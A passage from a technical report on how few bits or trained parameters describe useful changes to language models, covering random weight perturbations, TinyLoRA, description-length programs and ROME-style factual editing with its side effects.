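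Better candidates exist but are rarer. Cendra and colleagues also searched with Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new candidate based on earlier scores rather than at random. On Countdown, with a model of 3 billion parameters, one run found a perturbation that scored 34.5% by itself. The original model scored 15.5%, and the average over ten runs was 19.7%. Later runs did not find that perturbation again. Each candidate consists of 65 numbers, so specifying this one at 16 bits per number takes 1,040 bits plus the seed for the directions. This is still tiny, but about a hundred times as long as the index of one random seed.

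Gan and Isola also examined what had improved, using a 3-billion-parameter model and keeping 50 of 3,000 seeds, a choice that takes 363 bits to specify. Accuracy on 1,319 GSM8K test problems was 86.7%. In 19.0% of the problems, the original model had found the right number but had written it in a form that a strict checker rejected, for instance without the required marker in front. In another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the new one was right. The other 55.4% were correct both before and after, and 0.7% went from correct to wrong.

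About three fifths of the newly accepted answers were therefore due to format. A required format is easy to specify and applies to every problem, so a short index should be enough to pick it out. In the paper's main comparison, the same unmodified model scores 79.8%, presumably with a more lenient checker, and the improvement from there is only about seven points. The 12.3% is more interesting, but it doesn't show that any single perturbed network reasons better, because voting among many answers also corrects mistakes.

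### The same gains from a frozen model

Gan and Isola interpret the selected networks as experts that lie close to the pretrained weights, each good at some tasks and worse at others. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and asked whether they depend on changing the weights. Perturbing only one component in the first block of a 7-billion-parameter model gave at least 85% of the full gain on Countdown.

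They then left the weights unchanged and instead added a random number to the model's score for each possible next token, always taking the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed and stay the same at every step and for every problem, so each seed is an arbitrary bias toward some tokens and against others. As in RandOpt, they then scored the candidates on 200 problems, kept the best 50, and took a vote.

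The results below are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500. The number of bits covers only the choice of candidates.

| Method | Bits in the index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 0 | 63.3% |
| Vote over 50 ordinary random samples | 0 | 77.7% |
| Perturbed weights, best 50 of 1,000 | 282 | 74.7% |
| Perturbed weights, best 50 of 5,000 | 400 | 80.7% |
| Random output biases, best 50 of 1,000 | 282 | 81.3% |

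With equal numbers of candidates, the output biases did better than the perturbed weights. With 5,000 candidates, the perturbed weights solved only two fewer problems out of 300 than the output biases. Dufour and colleagues also used the original code to run both methods with 5,000 candidates on four models and seven tasks. The difference was not statistically significant in 22 of the 28 cases, and each method did better in three of the other six.

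The second row of the table shows ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, with nothing selected using training problems. Voting over 50 such samples gave 14.4 of the 18 points that the best method gained. For a strong model on this kind of problem, most of the improvement seems to come from running the model many times, and a little from the index.

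Selection helps weaker models more. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% with one answer, 24.9% with voting alone, and 40.4% with selected output biases. But selection can also find a shortcut. When the task was to sort chemical reactions into ten classes, both methods raised the same model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, exactly the score for always giving the most common class. Specifying one class out of ten takes 3.3 bits, so the chemistry "expert" may have simply given the same answer every time.

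These results remove the need to assume that random noise finds expert networks. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't rule out such networks, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters. When they checked individual networks, the best single perturbation gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones.

Gröger and colleagues found somewhat more. They drew 300 perturbations of each of 18 models, kept the 20 that did best on GSM8K, and retested each one separately on new problems. In 12 of the models at least one still improved on the original, and on average a fifth of the 20 did. They repeated the search for nine other behaviors, such as answering in French or returning the last word of the input. For each behavior they had measured how far they could change the size and direction of a trained shift before it lost half its effect.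 Random search succeeded in 17% of the quarter of cases that tolerated the most change, and in none of the quarter that tolerated the least. We would expect this from log₂(1/δ), since a behavior that tolerates a less precise shift takes fewer bits to specify.

The index is still short despite the criticism, because output biases also come from seeds, and choosing 50 of 1,000 takes 282 bits. Freezing the model also leaves less doubt about where the ability comes from. Since no weights changed, the original network did all the arithmetic in every answer. The index only affected which of the network's possible answers came out, which counts as selection under this report's definitions.

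The argument is less direct for perturbed weights, because the altered network could in principle compute something different. Dufour and colleagues tested this by approximating the effect of the noise as a shift in the output scores proportional to the size of the perturbation. At the noise level they used, the approximation reproduced 90% of the cases in which the perturbed network ranked a different token first. But they compared the two on fixed text, and small differences can grow as a model writes a long answer.

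## How short have descriptions of useful changes turned out to be?

The seed experiments tried random changes to find useful ones, but training usually finds better ones. Several groups have measured how few bits or trained numbers are enough to describe the changes that training finds. For grade-school math, a few hundred bits are enough if the receiver already has a good language model and the code to apply the bits. How much those bits improve the model is less certain, because the model's score before the change depends on the testing method.

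### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each one occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. For a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define two lengths:

C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task,

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest such program when it can also read θ.

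A task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and its complexity conditional on the model is that length when the program can use the model. The difference is the information the model contains about the task at that score. Nobody can measure this difference yet, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems without a language model.

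The definition grew out of an argument about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it out. Supporters pointed out that a thousand examples, a few trained parameters or a good prompt could make a pretrained model useful. Critics replied that scores on many tasks keep rising as the fine-tuning dataset grows. Both observations can be true under a definition that includes the target score, since a short program may be enough for 70% while 80% takes a much longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they could reach against program length, and they set no threshold below which a change counts as superficial.

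They tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, a set of requests with rules that code can check, such as using only lowercase letters. For each task they wrote many programs, each containing a compressed prompt, compressed training data or an adapter. They kept those that no other program matched or beat on both length and score.

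Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits brought the largest to 72.2%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with reference translations.

Most of those bits are probably code. The shortest programs on the curves were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt program appears to take 3,704 bits. That would leave about 650 bits for the math prompt and 290 for the translation prompt, and 290 bits is only 36 characters of plain text. The prompts can be longer than that because the model helps to decompress them. As with the labels in prequential coding, each token takes few bits if the model already assigns it a high probability. A model that has learned French can largely predict the French half of an example translation,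 so that half adds few bits. The pretrained model therefore shortens the description both by supplying the skill and by reducing the bits needed to encode the example.

A model trained only to continue text also won't necessarily answer a question with a worked solution in the form the grader expects. An example in the prompt shows that form, so some of the rise to 72.2% is probably due to format.

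Making the program 275 times as long, about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), raised the largest model's score by six more points, to 78.4%. Much longer programs did hardly any better. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval.

SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only at 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably contained the whole fine-tuned network. A much shorter description must exist, because sending the 30-million-bit math dataset and repeating the training would reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length. The researchers may have missed it because their data programs used partly different learning rates. The 6.2-gigabyte figure is therefore a poor measure of how much information the task needs.

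They also tried a hybrid program, which stores a few batches of training data and a trained multiplier for the update that each batch produces in each layer. It did not improve the curves. They don't know whether this means that the curves are close to the true minimum or only that this idea didn't work.

### What post-training moves into the decoder

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also started from the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo 3, which the developers had already fine-tuned after pretraining. SmolLM3's best score was 82.8% on GSM8K, up from 58.4% when starting from the pretrained version, and 70.5% on IFEval, up from 49.6%. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores, whereas the pretrained Olmo had needed 5 million bits to reach its best math score.

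But the post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede could explain part of the effect. The post-training data is also large, about 45 billion tokens for Olmo, or 180 gigabytes at four bytes per token. The trained weights are part of the decoder, so the message doesn't have to include what the model already learned from this data.

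A change can therefore have a short description relative to a post-trained model but a long one relative to the pretrained model. This may be true of the 13-parameter result, which also started from a post-trained model.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues call their method TinyLoRA. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by strength. Each has an input direction, an output direction and a number for its strength. TinyLoRA takes the r strongest of them and changes the weight matrix W to

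W′ = W + U Σ (v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + … + v_u P_u) Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the r input directions, the columns of U are the r output directions, and Σ holds the r strengths. Each P_i is a fixed random r-by-r matrix. Training changes only the numbers v_1 to v_u.

The main experiments use r = 2. For an input vector x, Vᵀx gives two numbers measuring how well x matches the two input directions. The sum in brackets is a 2 by 2 matrix that mixes these numbers, Σ scales them, and U turns them back into a full-size vector. The update can alter every entry of W, but it responds only to the two input directions to which W responds most strongly, and it changes the output only along the two corresponding output directions. All of these directions come from the base model. Keeping more than two made the results worse, perhaps because the few trained numbers were then harder to optimize.

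Several matrices can share the same trained numbers. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, or 196 in total. The figure of 13 presumably comes from using one number for every 16 matrices, rounded up. Each number would then change as many as 16 matrices at once, each in its own fixed direction.

Morris and colleagues trained the numbers by reinforcement learning on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Training one number raised the score by about four points, training 13 raised it from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Larger models needed fewer numbers to reach 95% of their best score, while very small updates barely helped small models. This fits the seed experiments, in which useful perturbations were more common in larger models. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, storing each number in 32 bits gave better results than storing it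 in 16, even when the total number of bits was the same.

Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen2.5 models to do equally well, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the 13 numbers may work partly by helping the model draw on problems it remembers.

### How good was the model before the change?

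In a second experiment in the same work, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems with a different prompt format. With 13 numbers, it reached 91.8% on the same test, up from a starting score of 88.2% that they took from earlier work. That is a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 15 in the first experiment.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, independently tested TinyLoRA on ten models. They scored each model both by sampling answers from its probabilities and by always taking the most likely next token (greedy decoding). The same Qwen model started even higher, and its score did not change. The table shows its GSM8K scores in percent, all with reinforcement learning.

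| Experiment | Trained numbers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on GSM8K | 13 | 76 | 91 |
| Original, trained on harder problems | 13 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
| Independent test, sampled answers | 16 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| Independent test, greedy decoding | 16 | 91.7 | 91.6 |

The final scores lie within a point of each other, while the starting scores differ by almost 16. Most of the 15-point gain therefore probably made up for something in how the first experiment prompted the model or graded its answers. That doesn't explain everything, since the model reached 95% with 120 numbers in the first experiment, higher than any score in the table.

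The same problem appears on the harder tests. In their second experiment, Morris and colleagues raised the score on MATH-500 from 64.6% to 74.6% with 13 numbers. The average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. With 196 numbers, they reached 87% of that gain. But Kulkarni and colleagues measured 75.4% on MATH-500 for the unchanged model with greedy decoding, slightly above the 74.6% reached with 13 numbers.

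Their test differed in some ways from that of Morris and colleagues. They shared one set of numbers among all the matrices, trained on a different selection of problems, and cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. Morris and colleagues allowed at least three times as many tokens and suggest that the tiny updates may work partly by making the model write longer solutions, so the 1,024-token limit could have hidden some of that effect.

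Kulkarni and colleagues did find gains in the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training. With 16 trained numbers, its GSM8K score rose from 64.9% to 77.6% when they sampled answers, but only from 88.0% to 88.5% with greedy decoding. Switching the unchanged model from sampling to greedy decoding raised the score by 23 points. This switch has a very short description, and multiplying the model's last matrix by a large number has nearly the same effect, because it makes the model almost certain to pick its most likely token. Much of the gain with sampling probably came from making the model choose its preferred tokens more consistently. On MATH-500, the gain was still 3.7 points with greedy decoding, so the 16 numbers may do more than this on harder problems.

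Their largest gain from two trained numbers was on a math model with 1.5 billion parameters. Using Bayesian optimization, they raised its greedy GSM8K score by 27 points from 41.5%. The two numbers take 32 bits, at 16 bits each. The unchanged model often got stuck repeating itself, and part of the gain came from stopping this. An instruction to stop repeating is simple, but following it helps a lot when the model can otherwise solve the problem.

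Reinforcement learning with up to four trained numbers changed the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by less than two points. So an update this small can't be relied on to produce large gains in every pretrained model. A longer message or different fixed directions might do better.

### Reward bits and demonstration bits

Supervised training did worse with the same 13 numbers. In Morris and colleagues' first experiment, it raised the score from 76% to only 83%, and training 120 numbers raised the score to 84%. Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained numbers. They attribute the difference to how much information each kind of training presents to the model.

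In supervised training, the model learns from a written solution y to a problem x. Encoding y with the model's own predictions takes −log₂ p(y | x) bits. A 200-token solution that averages one bit per token would take 200 bits, almost as many as the 13 numbers can hold. Only some of these bits describe how to solve the problem. The rest describe wording and layout, but the training objective treats all tokens alike.

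In reinforcement learning, the model's own solutions contain plenty of randomness, but the receiver can regenerate them from the model and a seed. The only news is whether the program that checks the answers accepts each one. If the model is right with probability p, this takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average, which is never more than one. At p = 0.5 it is exactly one bit, and at 0.76 it is about 0.8. With four solutions per problem, the rewards carry at most four bits per problem each time the model attempts it. Features of the solutions that go with a correct answer get reinforced again and again, while the influence of irrelevant features tends to cancel out over many samples.

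The run used 7,500 problems, with four solutions to each, over three passes. This produced 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. More passes would not raise the total indefinitely, because the checker compares each answer with an answer key, and a receiver who has the problems and the key can work out every reward. If an answer takes ten bits, the key takes 75,000 bits however long the training lasts. The finished adapter takes only 208 bits, so nearly all of the reward information is either redundant or lost.

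Reward bits may also help explain why some models hardly improve. Kulkarni and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-8B solved about 3% of its training problems at the start, which gives at most 0.2 bits per reward. The method compares solutions within groups of four, so the model learned nothing from the 90% of groups in which all four solutions got the same reward.

The argument about bits doesn't fully explain why supervised training did worse. Both methods could reach the same 2^208 possible networks, including the one that scored 91% with reinforcement learning. Supervised training didn't find that network because its objective rewards matching the wording of the demonstrations, and a different network does that best. The result therefore shows that a supervised objective makes poor use of a very small adapter, not that a good solution takes more bits to describe when it is learned from demonstrations.

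The number of bits in a demonstration also depends on who wrote it. Suppose the sender uses the model's own solutions and keeps the first correct one for each problem. The receiver can regenerate the attempts from a seed and needs only the position of the correct one. For a model that is right 76% of the time, sending that position takes about one bit on average, even if the solution runs to hundreds of tokens. Morris and colleagues trained on solutions from an existing dataset and note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

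### Randomly chosen parameters

TinyLoRA chooses its directions carefully. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues instead trained small sets of parameters chosen at random. They measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning each set closed:

share of the gap = (score with n trained parameters − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before).

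Training 10 to 100 random parameters closed up to half the gap between a model's starting score and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This pattern held across tasks, model families and sizes, as well as for reasoning models and when models used more computation to answer.

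At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000, or 20 kilobytes. A seed can determine their positions, whereas freely choosing the best 100 out of 7 billion could have added another 2,700 bits. As with the programs above, the first half of the improvement takes few bits, and most of the rest takes about a hundred times as many. If a model initially fails because of format, fixing that alone could close a large part of the gap.

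"Up to half" refers to the best cases. In the experiment on super weights described earlier, training thousands of random weights achieved only half of what a LoRA adapter did. The two studies used different models, tasks and choices of layers, so their results don't contradict each other, but no fixed number of parameters is enough to get half of every improvement.

Donoway and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, since a better selection might require fewer. They think of each trained parameter as helping to encode which of the model's existing abilities to use, and suggest that the shape of the curve could help distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching one. *Bits That Count* (2026) makes a similar distinction using excess description length, and reports that when a model already has the ability, a few bits in a single example can often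 unlock much of its best performance.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a later method that looks for hidden behaviors. It trains a random fraction of a model's parameters for 100 steps and compares how quickly the behavior appears with how quickly it appears when all parameters are trained. It then repeats the comparison on control models, which are similar but should not have the behavior, because fast learning might otherwise only mean that the behavior is easy to learn.

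### The same score for different reasons

The program lengths, the 13 numbers and the random parameters all put an upper limit on the description length needed to reach a score. A model can reach that score by using the required format, choosing its tokens more consistently, no longer repeating itself, or solving problems it could not solve before. These changes may have descriptions of the same length.

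The limits restrict where an ability can have come from, and the limit on the 13 numbers is the stricter one. The receiver puts those numbers into a fixed formula and does no training, so everything the new network can do comes from the base model, the formula and 208 bits. With training data, the receiver has to run the training, and that computation might build something that was neither in the base model nor spelled out in the data. In both cases, testing whether the base model already had the ability requires a comparison with a network that lacks it, such as the randomly initialized Olmo on which no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K.

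## What does a rank-one factual edit add to the network?

Nobody can list everything a network needs to solve word problems, so it is hard to say how much of an improvement in math is new to the network. A single fact is easier to assess. Suppose an edit makes a language model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The information the edit had to add fits in one short sentence.

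*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which makes factual edits by adding a rank-one update to one weight matrix. Much of the later work on editing started from ROME, and newer methods have since overtaken it. It is still useful to work through because its formula shows where every number in the update comes from.

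### A weight matrix as a memory

GPT models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the vector at each position separately. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the MLP turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into one of 6,400, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W, to return to 1,600 numbers. ROME changes only W in one of the 48 layers.

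The method treats W as a key-value memory. The 6,400 numbers that enter W form a key, k, and the 1,600 numbers that come out form its value, Wk. When the model reads "Space Needle", the key for that name should retrieve a value that encodes facts about the tower, and later layers turn those facts into words.

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by experiment. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed far more than attention at that position.

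An edit needs a new key k*, a new value v*, and a change to W that connects them:

1. To get k*, run the model on the subject's name after each of 20 short random texts, and average the keys at the last token of the name.
2. To get v*, freeze all the weights, replace the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model answers "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower doesn't turn into something else.
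3. Change W so that k* retrieves v*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining left W at the minimum of the total squared error between WK and V. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

The edited matrix Ŵ should minimize the same error, but subject to Ŵk* = v*. The constraint adds a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector with 1,600 entries:

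Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. Writing C for K Kᵀ, which is symmetric, leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by k* and replacing Ŵk* with v* gives

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*).

The numerator is the difference between the value we want and the value W returns now. The denominator is a single number that scales this difference so that k* retrieves exactly v*. Because V has dropped out of the formula, we can compute the edit without knowing what the memory holds. We only need C, which describes how large and how correlated the entries of typical keys are. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that the model produced from Wikipedia text.

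Suppose keys have only two entries, C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and k* = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. For any key (x₁, x₂), the edit adds (0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)(v* − Wk*). The second entry gets more weight because ordinary text uses it less. The edit therefore adds all of v* − Wk* for the key k*, but only a fifth of it for the key (1, 0).

### Four sizes for one edit

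The matrix W has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, and the update generally alters all of them. The update can be described in at least four ways, depending on how much computation the receiver does. The figures assume 16 bits per number.

| The message contains | Numbers | Bits | The receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| every entry of the update | 10,240,000 | 164 million | adds them to W |
| the two vectors Λ and C⁻¹k* | 8,000 | 128,000 | multiplies the vectors and adds the result |
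| v* and the subject's name | 1,600 | 25,600, plus the name | computes k* and applies the formula |
| a sentence stating the fact | none | about 100 | also finds v* by gradient descent |

"The Space Needle is in the city of Paris" has 40 characters, or 320 bits as plain text. Compression with a language model should reduce that to around 100 bits. If the sender and receiver share numbered lists of subjects, relations and objects, the message can be shorter still. CounterFact, the set of false facts that Meng and colleagues built for testing, has 20,391 subjects, about 34 relations and 749 objects. Specifying one of each takes 14.3 + 5.1 + 9.5 bits, or about 29.

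The sentence needs a much more capable decoder than the list of entries does. The receiver needs the network, the editing code, the seed for the random texts, and C. C is a symmetric 6,400 by 6,400 matrix with about 20 million distinct entries, twice as many as the update. But it is the same for every edit to that layer, and a receiver with the same Wikipedia articles can recompute it. Once the receiver has all this, each further fact takes only another sentence and about two seconds on one graphics processor.

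A receiver with the network could therefore work out almost everything in the 8,000 numbers from the sentence. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that every row of a ROME update is a multiple of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Someone who has the update and C can also work backwards, recovering the direction of k* and comparing it with the keys of candidate names to identify the edit's subject.

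### Old parts and a new link

A rank-one factual edit adds a link between one key and one value, and relies on the base network for nearly everything else. If the edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the network's earlier layers turn the words "Space Needle" into a recognizable key. Its attention then carries the retrieved value to the position where the network predicts the answer, and its later layers turn that value into the word "Paris".

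One can read the edit as a selection. The network already had the subject, the object and the ability to say what city something is in, so the edit only picks one combination from a list that anyone could have written down beforehand. Some of the generated text supports this reading. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. The edit contained nothing about Loch Lomond, so that detail must have come from pretraining.

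The case for construction is that the network lacked the link before the edit. The statements in CounterFact are false, and the model usually gives them a lower probability than the true ones. We can list every possible link without the network containing them, just as we can list every possible phone number without knowing which one belongs to a particular person.

The edit constructs a link between a building and a new location, with a payload of a few dozen bits. Everything the network then does with that link is selection of abilities it already had. Such a small payload can affect so many sentences because the edit only had to change the location, and the network could already use a building's location in many ways.

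A factual edit has to add less information when the network already gives the correct answer some of the time. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used ordinary LoRA fine-tuning to teach a model the code numbers of 800 medical terms. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If at least one was correct, the model learned the code after 2.9 passes through the data on average, compared with 11.4 passes for the other terms. An answer that comes up once in 50 samples has a probability of about 0.02 and takes 5.6 bits to specify, while picking one of the roughly 19,000 codes from scratch takes 14.2 bits. In a similar experiment with gene terms, training on some codes rarely helped with others. The model got only 5.8% of the untrained codes right at any point, so arbitrary links mostly have to be supplied one by one.

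### The old fact is still there

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that an edit mostly overrides the old fact rather than replacing it. They looked for a mask, a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would restore the original answers. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits and then tested it on edits to other facts.

For ROME in GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the matrix made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of the unseen edits. Across three models and two editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. The mask's training never involved these facts, so the mask could not have stored the original answers, and they must still have been in the network.

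Holmov and colleagues trace the effect to an unusually strong signal from the edited layer, which draws too much attention in later layers. GPT-2 XL gave the true answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing and the inserted ones 0.87 afterwards. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%. So the new link works somewhat differently from the links that pretraining produces, because it reaches the same output by being much stronger.

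### How far the new fact spreads

Meng and colleagues designed tests that counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the true one. ROME succeeded in 100% of cases in GPT-2 XL. With reworded prompts, the new object was more probable in 96.4% of cases, up from 24.7% before the edits. For similar subjects that should not have changed, such as other buildings in the same city, the true object was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9% on reworded prompts, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

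Rewording a question is an easy test of an edit, because the reworded question usually contains the same name and so produces nearly the same key. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits have the right effects on related facts. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Prince should also become that person's sibling, and the answer to a question about the professions of Prince's siblings should change, but Prince's mother should stay the same. The tests used only successful edits and only questions for which the model had the necessary facts before the edit.

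With ROME, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5% of the questions about logical consequences and about 38% of those that combined the new fact with another one. It was right on only 37.6% of the questions about other facts on the same subject that should not have changed. The similar-subject test had missed this damage because it had no questions about the edited subject itself. Accuracy was much higher on questions that used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at 86.8% or more for every model and method. Presumably the earlier layers produce similar keys for both names.

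We would expect these failures from the formula. The update acts on a key in proportion to how well the key matches C⁻¹k*, and a question that starts from the object, or from a third person, may not produce a matching key in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues note that edits work in only one direction, so making the model name the Space Needle as a landmark in Paris would take a second edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that edits to higher layers carry over poorly even to rephrased prompts.

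Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and stating the fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. Both methods supply about the same information, a single sentence, but every layer has access to a sentence in the prompt, whereas ROME changes one layer's response to one key. How widely a network applies new information therefore depends on where the information enters as well as how much there is.

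### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues took their results as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. If so, editing a fact should work best in the layers where noise experiments locate it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they repeated the noise experiment and edited the fact in each of several layers.

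The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the location of the individual fact raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that the experiment located there. ROME scored above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for much of the variance. But the result was similar with other measures of success, other editing methods and another model.

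Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. If so, editing a layer that never held the fact can still override it. This fits the later finding that the old fact survives the edit, and it counts against seeing the edit as rewriting a database entry.

ROME doesn't need an MLP. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied it to Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor separate MLPs, and edits worked in three different matrices and in many early and middle layers. Any matrix can act as a key-value memory in the sense that ROME's derivation requires, so a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held one before the edit.

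### Damage from one edit and from many

The update becomes enormous when the denominator in the formula for Λ, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, is very small compared with the numerator. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces such a case with a single edit that places China in Antarctica and makes the model's perplexity 50 times higher. When the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, the denominator and the size of the update can both fall outside their usual ranges by a factor of about a thousand.

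Repeated edits cause damage more gradually. The formula protects typical keys through C, but it doesn't require earlier edits to survive. A second edit changes the value for the first edited key by

Λ₂ (C⁻¹k₂)ᵀ k₁,

which is zero only if the two keys happen to be unrelated in this sense. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, made 100 ROME edits in a row to LLaMA-2-7B. New edits still took hold 93% of the time, but by the end only 52% of all the edits were still in place. The model's average score on eight general tests was 32.7 before editing, 32.6 after ten edits, 26.8 after twenty and 18.3 after a hundred.

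Better methods postpone the damage from repeated edits. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a corrected version of ROME called r-ROME made 5,000 consecutive edits without a collapse, while the original had failed within 100. Performance on other tasks still slowly declined. The evidence is mixed on MEMIT, a successor from the same group that spreads its changes over several layers. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME lost all its edits within 25 steps while MEMIT kept all its edits in GPT-J. In LLaMA-2-7B, however, Lin and colleagues found that 100 MEMIT edits did more harm than 100 ROME edits, with an average score of 3.1. The results seem to depend heavily on the model and how the edits are grouped.

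Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied what an edit disturbs inside a small transformer. They trained it on 2,048 made-up entities arranged in rings, with facts such as which entity comes two places after another. The network's internal vectors for the entities formed rings too. The researchers then used ROME to give one entity a wrong neighbor. Accuracy on facts about a different ring fell by about 2 percentage points when the wrong answer was one place away from the right one, and by 67 points when it was two places away. In the second case, the internal vectors no longer formed rings. Across edits that corrected the model's own mistakes, the amount of distortion in the vectors explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

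In a network this small, entities share so much structure that changing one entity's representation disturbs the rest. Larger models have more capacity, but Nishi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used MEMIT to change the order of the months in Llama 3 8B. The side effects add nothing to the edit's description length, because the receiver reproduces them by applying the edit. That length therefore puts no useful limit on how much damage the edit can do.

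### Editing in 2026

Recent evaluations are much less favorable than the original tests. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked edited models to write out their answers and used another model to judge whether the meaning was right. This is harder than making one word more probable than another. After a long series of edits, ROME scored close to zero on everything. AlphaEdit, a newer method, did best among the methods that change weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer 69.5% of the time, but drew correct conclusions from the new facts only 8.6% of the time.

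They also edited a model trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows its percentage scores after a series of edits. SCR stores the new facts as text and puts the relevant ones into the prompt, without changing the weights.

| Method | New fact | Reworded question | Unrelated facts | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
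| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

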